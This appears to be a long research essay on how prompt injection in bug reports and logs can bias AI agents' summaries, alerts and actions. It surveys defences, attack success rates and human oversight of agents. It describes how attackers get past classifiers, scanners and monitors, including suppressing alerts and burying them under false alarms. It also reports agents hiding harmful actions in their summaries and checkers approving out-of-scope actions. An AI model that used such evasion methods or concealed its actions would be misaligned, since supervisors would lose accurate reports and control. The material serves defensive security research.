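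Outsiders' text can also arrive through the channels that the classifier trusts. In *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much freedom agent defences leave open, researchers put the instruction to make each call in the user's message, and auto mode allowed every call they tried. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message. But if the maintainer pastes a bug report into the chat, or a program delivers each new report to the agent as if it were the user's request, the classifier may treat the stranger's words as the maintainer's. CLAUDE.md is another route. Anthropic doesn't let the classifier read its settings from the project's own files, because someone could slip in a rule that permits harmful actions. But it does let the classifier read CLAUDE.md from the same place, so maintainers should review changes to that file as carefully as changes to permissions.

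An argument in a tool call can be wrong even if it contains no persuasive wording. "mirror.example.net" is a valid address, and the classifier isn't shown who supplied it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) names legitimate arguments that come from untrusted data as one of the gaps that remain even when fixed code enforces the policy. It recommends asking a person when an action depends on untrusted data, as well as when the tool is dangerous.

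Labels could give the classifier the missing information without showing it the text of tool results. Claude Code already lets a developer's own code attach a note to a tool result, and the classifier reads the note but not the result. Code that tracks where data came from could use the note to record that an address appeared in report 412, whose author is outside the project. The note could also name the owner of job abc123, provided the name comes from the system's records and not from a field that a stranger can fill in.

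### A verdict without an explanation

A supervisor who wants to know why the agent changed the package source learns little from the classifier. Most approved actions pass at the first stage, where the classifier produces one token and no reasoning. For a blocked action, the user usually sees the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". They can open a list of recent denials, read the exact command and let the agent try it again. Like a template, the list accurately records what the agent attempted, but the user has to work out whether the rule applied.

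Auto-review returns a written rationale with each rejection, and the rationales that Yang and colleagues collected show that these can be useful. In one run with explicit limits, Auto-review rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, the rationale mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. The checker had detected the lack of permission but approved the action anyway because it predicted little damage. A yes or no would have hidden this, and the remedy is different from the one for a checker that fails to detect the limits.

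But Auto-review reads tool results, so an outsider's text could influence its rationale as well as its verdict. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated tests misled it into approving some commands. A checker that doesn't read tool results could write a safer explanation, for example that the user never mentioned a new package source. But it couldn't explain why the build failed or judge whether the reporter's remedy was right, so the maintainer would still have to find that out elsewhere.

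The classifier also judges only what the agent tries to do. If the stranger's text leads the agent to label report 412 "routine", the classifier has no grounds to block the label, because the maintainer asked for that kind of label. If the text leads the agent not to alert anyone about a security problem, there is no tool call for the classifier to examine. The evening summary is a message, not a tool call, so it reaches the maintainer without passing through the classifier.

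## Whether a report of known origin is a true report

Templates and labels establish where the words in a maintainer's evening report came from. The maintainer also needs to know whether the report is accurate and complete, because a report in which every word has a known source could still list a serious security flaw as minor.

Designers of label systems mostly leave accuracy out of scope. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), for example, describes TACIT, in which an agent writes programs in Scala and a compiler rejects any program that could leak protected data. The paper lists correctness as a non-goal, because an agent that does nothing unsafe "may still produce wrong results". People who want models to write reports reply that wrong results harm a supervisor as much as unsafe actions do.

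### Harm without a forbidden action

Suppose an honest user files report 420, explaining that the program exposes passwords. A stranger who is exploiting the flaw adds a comment that leads the model to summarise the problem as cosmetic. The agent calls only permitted tools, no secret leaves the project, and the summary reaches the maintainer with a label that correctly names both writers. The maintainer leaves the flaw unfixed, although no rule has failed.

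In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) review defences in which fixed code allows or blocks each of an agent's actions. They conclude that this approach "does nothing about injections whose payload is text", such as a document that leads the agent to write a misleading summary. They expect this gap to grow as people act on more text written by agents. Their employer, LaunchSafe, builds its security tools on this kind of defence, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

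The outsider doesn't have to write an instruction. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data from one request to the next, points out that an agent can follow the user's intended steps exactly and still send money to an account an attacker supplied.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt injection as input that makes a model depart from its task. This excludes false information, because a model that faithfully summarises a false bug report is still doing its task. The definition is reasonable for a security proof, but it leaves out much of what can mislead a supervisor.

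### Independence is not accuracy

Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, separate several things that programmers mean by the integrity of data. One is correctness. A program f is correct if it gives the specified answer π(x) for every input x:

f(x) = π(x)

Another notion of integrity is non-interference, which needs no specification and requires only that untrusted input never changes the trusted output. A program that prints "no security problems today" every evening satisfies it because no bug report can affect the output, but an accurate severity rating can't, because the rating has to change when the bug report does. Li and colleagues therefore call non-interference a weaker notion of integrity than is needed in practice.

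In one of Costa and colleagues' tests of FIDES, Microsoft's label system, a user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which outsiders could have written, so the agent saw only trusted details such as amounts and dates. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the decision was labeled trusted. Hiding outsiders' text can therefore leave a decision less well informed but still labeled trusted.

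Code can guarantee correctness only where somebody can specify the right answer, such as the number of tool calls or the exact content of an edit. Nobody can specify the right summary of a bug report in that way. Li and colleagues also discuss data invariants, conditions that data must always satisfy, and these can help with completeness. If thirty bug reports arrived today, the evening report must have thirty entries, and code can check that without interpreting the reports.

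### The cases four systems left unsolved

Garby and colleagues found that only two attacks succeeded against their agent, Randori, both in the same test. In that test, the user tells the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but an outsider has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. An earlier defence, CaMeL, failed the same test. CaMeL's designers consider this case outside the threats they set out to stop.

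CaMeL's other failure came in a travel task, where the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. One review contained the planted recommendation, and the benchmark counted the attack as successful because that sentence appeared in the reply. TACIT's only failure had the same cause, and FIDES's designers had excluded a similar case from their count. Garby and colleagues argue that when four independent systems leave the same cases unsolved, those cases probably mark the "semantic limit of information-flow defences" rather than a weakness in any one design.

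The agreement among the four systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all ran the same benchmark and the argument rests on two kinds of case. But the conclusion also follows from the definition of a label, which records who could have influenced a piece of data. A genuine bill and a forged one in the same untrusted file have the same label, so no rule that looks only at labels can accept one and reject the other.

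The hotel case is less serious for a supervisor. If the reply attributes the recommendation to a reviewer, it accurately reports what the review contains, and a program can use labels to make that attribution. Labels can stop the forged bill only by blocking genuine bills too. Garby and colleagues confirmed that the attack fails when the agent may not endorse any untrusted data. But this restriction made three of the sixteen banking tasks impossible, because they ask the agent to read a file and act on it. The equivalent rule for bug triage would stop the agent from proposing any fix based on a stranger's report, even a correct one.

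### One bit as a colour and as a verdict

Designers can limit how much an outsider controls by restricting a model to a few possible answers, but this doesn't limit what the answers mean to the reader. Suppose a quarantined model answers a single yes/no question about report 412, and fixed code displays the answer in one of these ways:

```
Report 412   [blue tag]
Report 412   SAFE TO APPROVE
Report 412   A model that read only this report found no security problem.
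```

An outsider who controls one bit gains nothing if it only chooses between a blue and a green tag whose colours mean nothing. But if the bit controls whether "SAFE TO APPROVE" appears, the outsider may be able to decide whether the project starts fetching packages from their server.

The template makes this worse because the programmer's wording makes a model's opinion of a stranger's text look like an official verdict. The longer sentence can be just as wrong, but the maintainer can see that it is based on one model's reading of one report.

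A designer therefore has to consider how the reader will act on each possible value. In GitHub's triage panel, for example, an outsider who can raise the agent's confidence rating to "high" doesn't need to persuade the maintainer, because the change then skips review.

### Alerts that never arrive

In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider distinguish contamination, in which untrusted information reaches a trusted output, from suppression, in which the output loses information it should have contained. They illustrate the difference with three programs that should each output a trusted value t. In these programs, u is a value an attacker supplies, n is random noise, and xor mixes two values so that nobody can recover either from the result alone.

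| Program | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Output t and u side by side | Yes | No |
| Output t xor n | No | Yes |
| Output t xor u | Yes | Yes |

A report that lists every fact and then quotes the stranger resembles the program that outputs t and u side by side, because the reader can ignore the stranger's words. A summary in which the stranger's comment has replaced the password flaw resembles t xor u. Taint tracking deals with contamination, so it can mark that summary as untrusted, but a reader can't tell from the mark that a flaw is missing.

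An alert may leave nothing to mark. If a model decides whether to alert the security team, and an outsider's text changes the decision to "no", the team receives no message on which to display a label. But people still draw conclusions from silence. Suppose that 1% of sessions involve something harmful, and that a monitor raises an alert for 90% of those and for 5% of the others. When no alert arrives, the chance that the session was harmful is

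(0.01 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%

If outsiders can suppress the alert in every harmful session, the 0.10 becomes 1 and the chance that a quiet session is harmful rises to about 1%. A team that doesn't know outsiders can do this will underestimate that chance by a factor of ten.

One remedy is for code to write an entry for every session, such as "the monitor read this session and raised no alert". The negative answer then has a label, and code can check that no session lacks an entry. But people then have to keep a long list in which almost every line records that there was no alert.

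Alerts can also hide one another, even when all of them are true and correctly labelled. Suppose a team can investigate ten alerts a day, and a stranger files sixty bug reports that each justify an alert. If the agent's new package source triggers one more, and the team chooses at random, that alert has only a 16% chance of being investigated that day.

### What narrow answers remove

Supporters of labels and templates reply that narrow answers still keep out much adversarial content. Jacob and colleagues designed a bug-fixing agent in which a quarantined model reads the bug report and passes on only a category, the expected size of the fix, and a list of file and line numbers in the code. Another model, which hasn't seen the report, drafts three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report returns only the number of the best plan, so no sentence from the report reaches the model that writes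 the fix.

A supervisor who received such a report would be safe from false instructions, fraudulent links and appeals to urgency. However, the stranger could still point the agent to the wrong file or lead it to put the flaw in the wrong category. The supervisor would also learn only what the designer had provided fields for, so an unfamiliar kind of flaw might appear only as "other".

One advantage of numbers is that code can combine them. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, a quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is, and the agent uses the median of each score. One dishonest reviewer among twenty can barely move a median, and would have to write about half the reviews to control it. Bug triage offers less protection of this kind, because often only one person has reported a flaw.

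### Alarms that outsiders can raise but not lower

Designers can also let untrusted data raise an alarm but never lower one. Code sets one alarm level from recorded facts, a model sets another after reading the bug report, and the supervisor sees the higher of the two:

level shown = max(level from code, level from model)

If the agent adds an unfamiliar package source, code can set the level to "urgent", and nothing in report 412 can reduce it. This holds even if an outsider completely controls the model, as long as the outsider can't change the facts the code relies on. The model can still raise the level when it detects something the code would miss.

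Similar one-way rules already exist. The injection scanner in Claude Code can add a warning but can't approve an action. Narisetty and colleagues mention a "narrow-only" setting in Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules partly written by a model. They tested Progent without that setting, so the model could widen the agent's permissions after reading tool results, and they designed an attack to exploit this. The attack succeeded no more often than a standard one, but they tried only one handwritten attack on one weak agent, and they acknowledge that the attack may have been poor.

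A one-way rule produces false alarms, which outsiders can use to bury real ones. Code can list alarms based on recorded facts separately from other alarms and limit how many alarms each reporter can trigger. This limit does little against someone with many accounts, and it may hold back an honest reporter who has found several serious flaws.

A bigger difficulty is that triage has to lower alarms, because its purpose is to tell the maintainer which reports can wait. If every new report starts as "routine", the rule offers no protection, because a stranger who wants to hide a flaw only has to keep the report at that level. Starting every report as "needs a person" would prevent the stranger from hiding anything, but then the model couldn't save the maintainer any reading. The rule therefore works much better for the agent's actions, where code can set the starting level from facts, than for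 the content of bug reports.

### Originals and independent evidence

A report can also link to the original text. TACIT has a suitable channel for displaying it, although its designers built the channel to protect secrets. When the agent prints protected data, it receives only asterisks, while the user's terminal shows the real content. A triage tool could likewise display report 420 directly from the hosting service, so that no model could alter it.

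The reader then has to spend time on the original and is exposed to all the persuasive text that the narrow answers kept out. The original also helps only if someone opens it, and readers probably won't open report 420 if the model has rated it "minor".

Comparing a claim with independent evidence is a more direct test of whether it is true. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) does this for medical systems made of several models, by having a model check an outsider's text against the observations in the case. In about 84% of the cases where an undefended system had chosen the outsider's answer, the checker found the text unsupported. Models therefore often follow claims they would reject if asked to check them.

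The defence was weaker against an attacker who saw each final answer and rewrote the text before trying again. That attacker succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the defence. A triage agent that posts its conclusions publicly would let strangers learn from each attempt in the same way.

In the triage example, a checker could compare the claim that the package source is out of date with the build output and the package's official documentation. But bug reports are valuable largely because they contain information the project's maintainers don't yet have, and there may be no independent evidence for it until someone investigates.

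### What a human reader can rely on

Combining these measures gives the maintainer several guarantees that hold even if an outsider controls every model that reads the bug reports. Each depends on assumptions about the rest of the system:

| Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| The report lists every tool call with its exact arguments | Every call passes through code that records it, and the agent can't edit the record |
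| No outsider worded the fixed sentences | Outsiders can't change the templates |
| Every passage that an outsider could have influenced has a mark | Every source has the right label from the start, and tracking covers decisions as well as copied text |
| No outsider lowered an alarm that recorded facts had raised | Code shows the higher level, and outsiders can't change those facts |
| Every bug report has an entry | Code compares the entries with the hosting service's own list |

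The hardest assumption to meet is probably that every source starts with the right label. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specifies how to assign initial labels, and they expect deployments to fail at this step. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that users can accidentally paste an attacker's text into their own requests. This is a problem for both labels and Claude Code's classifier.

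Even if every assumption holds, the rating of report 420 may be wrong. The maintainer can accept a model's reading, which the stranger may have influenced, or read the report themselves and test whether the program exposes passwords.

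## How often injected text changes the report under each defence

A maintainer who accepts a model's rating of report 420 is assuming that the stranger's text didn't change the rating. Researchers have measured how often such text changes a model's report, though mostly with small models. In the most direct comparison, simple protections cut the attackers' success rate from 27% to 12%. But that test used attacks written in advance, and attackers who can adapt to a protection have usually defeated it.

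### Security logs under four defences

In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026), Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label security log entries, summarise them or recommend responses.

Each condition used 200 synthetic entries, of which 80 were harmless and 120 recorded an attack, such as a scan for weaknesses. A program inserted text meant for the model into each of the 120 attack entries, always in a field that an outsider can fill in, such as an attempted username. The researchers tried four kinds of text against every combination of task and defence, for a total of 48 conditions.

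An attempt succeeded if the report hid the danger. A label did this if it marked the entry as benign, and a recommendation did so if it advised no action or discouraged staff from escalating the case. A summary did so if it left out the attack, described the entry as harmless or accepted the injected instruction.

The first condition had no defence. The second put tags around each field. The other two kept the tags and added either a phrase filter or restricted output. The table shows the average success rate over the four kinds of injected text, with the rate for the most successful kind in brackets.

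| Defence | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% (68%) | 38% (96%) | 21% (39%) | 26.6% |
| Tags | 8% (17%) | 31% (75%) | 13% (37%) | 17.3% |
| Tags and phrase filter | 11% (22%) | 19% (35%) | 9% (21%) | 13.2% |
| Tags and restricted output | 12% (33%) | 16% (38%) | 8% (20%) | 11.8% |

The average in every row includes one kind of text that never worked and another that rarely did, so it understates how often an attacker who knew to use the other two would succeed. Those two kinds succeeded about half the time with no defence, a third of the time with tags, and just under a quarter of the time with either addition.

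The phrase filter and the restricted output were never tested together, so the last row doesn't show the combined effect of all the protections. The gap between 13.2% and 11.8% is also too small to rank the two, because each average covers 1,440 outputs and has a sampling error of about 2 points.

Summarising was the most vulnerable task. Pandey and Bhujang suggest this is because a summariser has more decisions to make, such as what to mention and how to express doubt. In the worst condition, 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None of them contained an explicit "benign" label, so a program that searched for that label would have found nothing wrong.

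### A wrong choice among prewritten sentences

With restricted output, the model can only choose among sentences the designer wrote, so neither it nor an outsider can show the reader their own words. In the worst condition, the model still chose a reassuring summary for about 46 of the 120 entries that recorded an attack. When it recommended a response, the most successful injected text led it to advise against action on 24 of the 120. Because the designer had written these sentences too, nothing in their wording would have alerted the reader.

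A model that picks a prewritten sentence gives less protection than a template filled in by code, because the model reads the username field before it picks. Code could count failed logins and print "Failed logins from this address in ten minutes: 212", and nothing typed into the username field would change the number. A designer who wants that protection therefore has to control what selects the sentence as well as who wrote it.

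Restricting the output may even have done harm. Against one kind of text, the share of attacks that the model labelled benign rose from 15% with tags alone to 33% with restricted output. Pandey and Bhujang think the narrow choice made the model choose "benign" more often when it was unsure, but they didn't test this. The task already asked for a label, so the restriction should have changed little. The rise may just reflect how sensitive the model was to small changes in the set-up.

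### One small model and synthetic logs

The rate for each individual condition has a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, so only the large differences are reliable. Real logs also contain fields that software has shortened or reformatted, which could help or hinder an attacker. The results don't include an error rate for the 80 harmless entries, so they don't show whether the defences caused more false alarms.

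The choice of model matters more. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared models on 135 security alerts without any injected text. GPT-5 identified nearly all the false alarms and did much better than less capable models, including the lightweight GPT-4o-mini. A model that interprets the evidence better may also be harder to mislead, but the test didn't measure this.

Pandey and Bhujang also found a reason not to apply their rates to newer models. They built a simulated analyst from published findings about older models and compared it with GPT-4o-mini. For one kind of injected text, the simulation predicted that 92% of undefended attacks would be labelled benign, but GPT-4o-mini labelled none of them benign. Findings about GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, may be just as poor a guide to the models in use now.

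### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The log experiment was a fixed test, in which the researchers wrote the injected text in advance and didn't revise it in response to the results. An adaptive attacker sees how a defence handles one text, changes the text and tries again. A low rate in a fixed test shows that a defence stops the attacks tested, but it is weak evidence that the defence would stop an adaptive attacker.

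In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of them designed to stop prompt injection, with methods tuned to each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The twelve included close relatives of the protections for model-written reports:

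| Protection | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text in the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| Three scanners (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor) | | Above 90% |
| PIGuard, another scanner | | 71% |

Combining several scanners didn't stop the attacks either. This suggests that layers may not fail independently, at least when they are all similar models. Nasr and colleagues still consider scanners useful against careless attackers.

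They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A team that tests its reporting model only with automated tools may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

Scanners can fail in fixed tests too. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid 32 attacks in cloud logs. Microsoft's scanner flagged one and Google's flagged none, although the scanners recognised the same text on its own.

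The adaptive attackers could see how the system responded, which a stranger filing a bug report may not be able to do. The search against the scanners also received each scanner's confidence score. A project can withhold some of this feedback by keeping its summaries and severity ratings private, but a stranger can still test attacks on a copy of the same product.

Persistence pays even against strong models. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent facing an adaptive attacker. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred of them would succeed with probability

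1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The real figure is lower, presumably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. But it is still more than thirteen times the single-attempt rate, so a project that accepts bug reports from anyone shouldn't plan around that rate.

### Rules enforced by code

FIDES's score of zero on AgentDojo also came from fixed attacks, although its guarantee depends on how the code works, not on that score. Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers haven't yet tested defences of this type as hard as Nasr's team tested the others. Narisetty's team began to do so by testing Progent, which checks tool calls against permissions.

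They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 24 AgentDojo tasks and repeated the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that can widen those permissions.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
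| Attacks that succeeded, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks finished, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The rules withstood the adaptive attack, and the results varied little between runs. Progent's designers had reported similar success rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers think the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average because wording chosen to persuade Progent's model worked less well on the agent itself. The office tasks don't help compare the defences, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence.

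Rules in code are still likely to hold up longer against attackers than a scanner, because an attacker can beat a scanner by finding wording it misclassifies, but wording has no effect on a fixed permission check. The attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions or find a model that can change the rules. The evidence supports this reasoning but doesn't settle it, since it comes from one weak attack on one weak model.

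*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concerns actions. It tests eight defences on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Progent and another defence, MELON, stopped almost all attacks that tried to make the agent call a forbidden tool. They did little against attacks that altered a value the agent copied, gave it false facts for an if-then decision, or spoiled a comparison such as finding the lowest price. In all three cases the resulting tool call looks legitimate. Progent also reduced the agent's score on ordinary tasks to below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

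This experiment also used GPT-4o-mini, so its exact rates may be out of date. But a false severity rating for report 420 is the same kind of error as a spoiled comparison, so a permission check would not block it.

### What the reader of the report is told

Few experiments score the text that a person reads, and nobody seems to have repeated the log comparison with the same defences on a leading 2026 model. Most tests of newer models count actions instead. In the tests of Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every injection, but a misleading summary wouldn't have counted as a failure. Shah likewise counted the commands that agents ran after reading altered logs. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86% for Llama 3.3 70B, so one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

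*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies injected text in log analysis and evaluates defences. *Poisoning the SOC*, which Seymour presented at the security conference DEF CON 34, studies how attackers can use logs to steer an agent's conclusions.

One small independent test, Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, did score summaries. Five small open models summarised security logs in 2,250 runs, and the injected text changed the summary in 16% of them. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs when the batch had one altered entry among ten, but it never succeeded with one among fifty, even though the altered entry still reached the model every time.

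This matters for systems that give each bug report its own quarantined conversation. The model then reads the stranger's text with no other reports beside it, so that text may be more likely to change its own entry. Tests on five small models can't show whether this holds for larger ones, so designers should test it before they rely on separation.

Models follow injected instructions much less often when the text comes from real websites. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two search engines for internet servers, and confirmed about 15,400 passages that gave instructions to AI systems. They selected 100 of these passages, put each in four formats, asked 13 models to summarise the resulting pages, and checked all 5,200 outputs by hand. Small open models followed the injected instruction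 in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

Small models followed the injected instruction in 8% of runs when a program had stripped the pages down to plain text, probably because stripping removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human visitors. They followed it less often when given the page's full code, but this was partly because the longer input often exceeded what a model could read, so it produced no usable summary. In six runs, a model warned about the injected instruction and followed it anyway, so a warning in a summary doesn't guarantee that the rest is sound.

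These low rates are reassuring about the web in late 2025, when most of the passages were copies of a few dozen standard texts. They don't show how a model would handle text written for one particular reader. Khodayari and colleagues also counted only whether the model obeyed an instruction, so their count would miss a summary slanted by a false claim.

The largest test that considers what the agent tells its reader is a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final message concealed this. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent email marks a message about a contract deadline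 as read and leaves it out of its summary.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second figure breaks down into two steps. About 16% of attempts led Gemini to take the harmful action, and in about 53% of those cases its message also passed as innocent:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

When Claude Opus 4.5 took a harmful action, its message hid it about 24% of the time. A compromised agent's summary therefore revealed the attack fairly often, even though the participants were trying to prevent that. But Gemini's summary failed to reveal it more than half the time, which is too often for a supervisor to treat a clean summary as evidence that nothing happened.

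The participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and the organisers had the vendors' filters switched off, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt. Newer models may also resist more attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

The replays also show how much the result of a fixed test depends on which models its attacks were collected from. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A company that tests its reporting model with attacks collected from weak models could easily record a perfect score.

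Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the published round, a language model used written criteria to judge whether each final message revealed the attack. The model was shown the harmful action, whereas a maintainer skimming thirty entries wouldn't know there was anything to find.

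## What supervisors lose without model-written text, and what they notice

Even an accurate, complete and properly labelled report may not protect anyone if the supervisor doesn't read it closely. The loss from removing model-written text therefore depends on how people use each kind of report. Most experiments on this are small, and companies that sell the products being studied ran or supported several of the larger ones.

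### Five measures of oversight

Oversight quality has five parts that a team can measure separately:

| Measure | What the team counts |
|---|---|
| Share reviewed | Runs or actions that a person looks at, out of all of them |
| Problems caught | Harmful actions that a person stops or corrects, out of all harmful actions |
| False alarms | Harmless actions that a person blocks or investigates |
| Time | Minutes of a person's attention per run |
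| Understanding | Correct answers to questions about what the agent did and why |

If a supervisor picks runs to read at random, then

problems caught = share of runs reviewed × share of problems spotted in those runs

Summaries let a person review many more runs but may make each problem harder to spot. False alarms also matter, because a person who refuses everything catches every problem but gets no work out of the agent.

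Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. These abilities roughly match the measures above, but the article sets no numbers. A prompt with a "deny" button gives a person the ability to intervene, even if they approve everything.

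These duties don't apply yet. For the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include screening job applicants, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, Lewis Silkin (2026) gives 2 August 2028. Article 14 would probably cover the recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, but not the maintainer with a bug-triage agent.

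### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

The largest direct test of approval prompts appears in Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode, the setting in which a classifier approves or blocks Claude Code's actions. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

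Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so subtraction gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the classifier. They blocked six of the 116 commands it allowed, so blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier blocked would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

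Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the sessions progressed, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers may well have caught fewer dangerous commands than people would at work, because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. But even if people at work caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The post gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Overblocking is unlikely to explain the classifier's score, though, because it blocked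 only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test on employees' sessions.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. The model graded 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each.

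Most testers approved the dangerous command even though it was on the screen, as it would be in a template. A misleading description played no part in their failure. But the study didn't vary how the prompt presented the command, so it can't show whether a clearer template or a model's explanation would have helped.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 interview study of software practitioners, cites an earlier approval figure of 93% for single prompts. It also describes one participant who clicks through repeated prompts without looking closely and another who sometimes turns them off.

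Anthropic reads the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, but the gap could have other causes. Most individual commands are harmless, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them. People may reject a plan just to ask for changes, not because it is dangerous. Plans are also more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things users approve, while most prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. Finally, people see few plans but dozens or hundreds of commands.

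An experiment with 113 US adults who don't work in software allows a partial test of these explanations. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had them supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action after reading a fixed, plain-language description that included the data, recipient or amount involved. This group blocked 59.6% of the out-of-bounds actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. It therefore refused about a quarter of all prompts:

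(0.596 × 7 + 0.059 × 11) ÷ 18 ≈ 27%

That is nine times the rate in Claude Code. People evidently do refuse single actions when many of the actions should be refused and the prompt describes them plainly. The sessions were also short, at about 11 minutes including the questionnaires, so participants had little time to get tired.

Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people stricter. For a second group, a model approved eight necessary actions and passed the other ten prompts to the participant. This raised the share of prompts that were for out-of-bounds actions from 39% to 70%, but participants blocked only 53.9% of those actions. Participants in a third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, saw 11 prompts on average, and approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked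 about. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, so its figures are less certain.

These results count against the idea that people examine plans closely just because plans are rare. But a reduction from 18 prompts to 10 is small compared with the 50 or more in Anthropic's study, so fatigue could still explain much of the gap in daily use. Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported a similarly high sense of control, although they had blocked different shares of the bad actions, so a company can't find out how well its supervisors are doing by asking them.

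Reports of real failures suggest that both the number of approval prompts and their content can weaken user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to the failure in 105. In 80 of these, the system approved actions automatically, sometimes because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without describing what the script would do. Some reports involved both problems.

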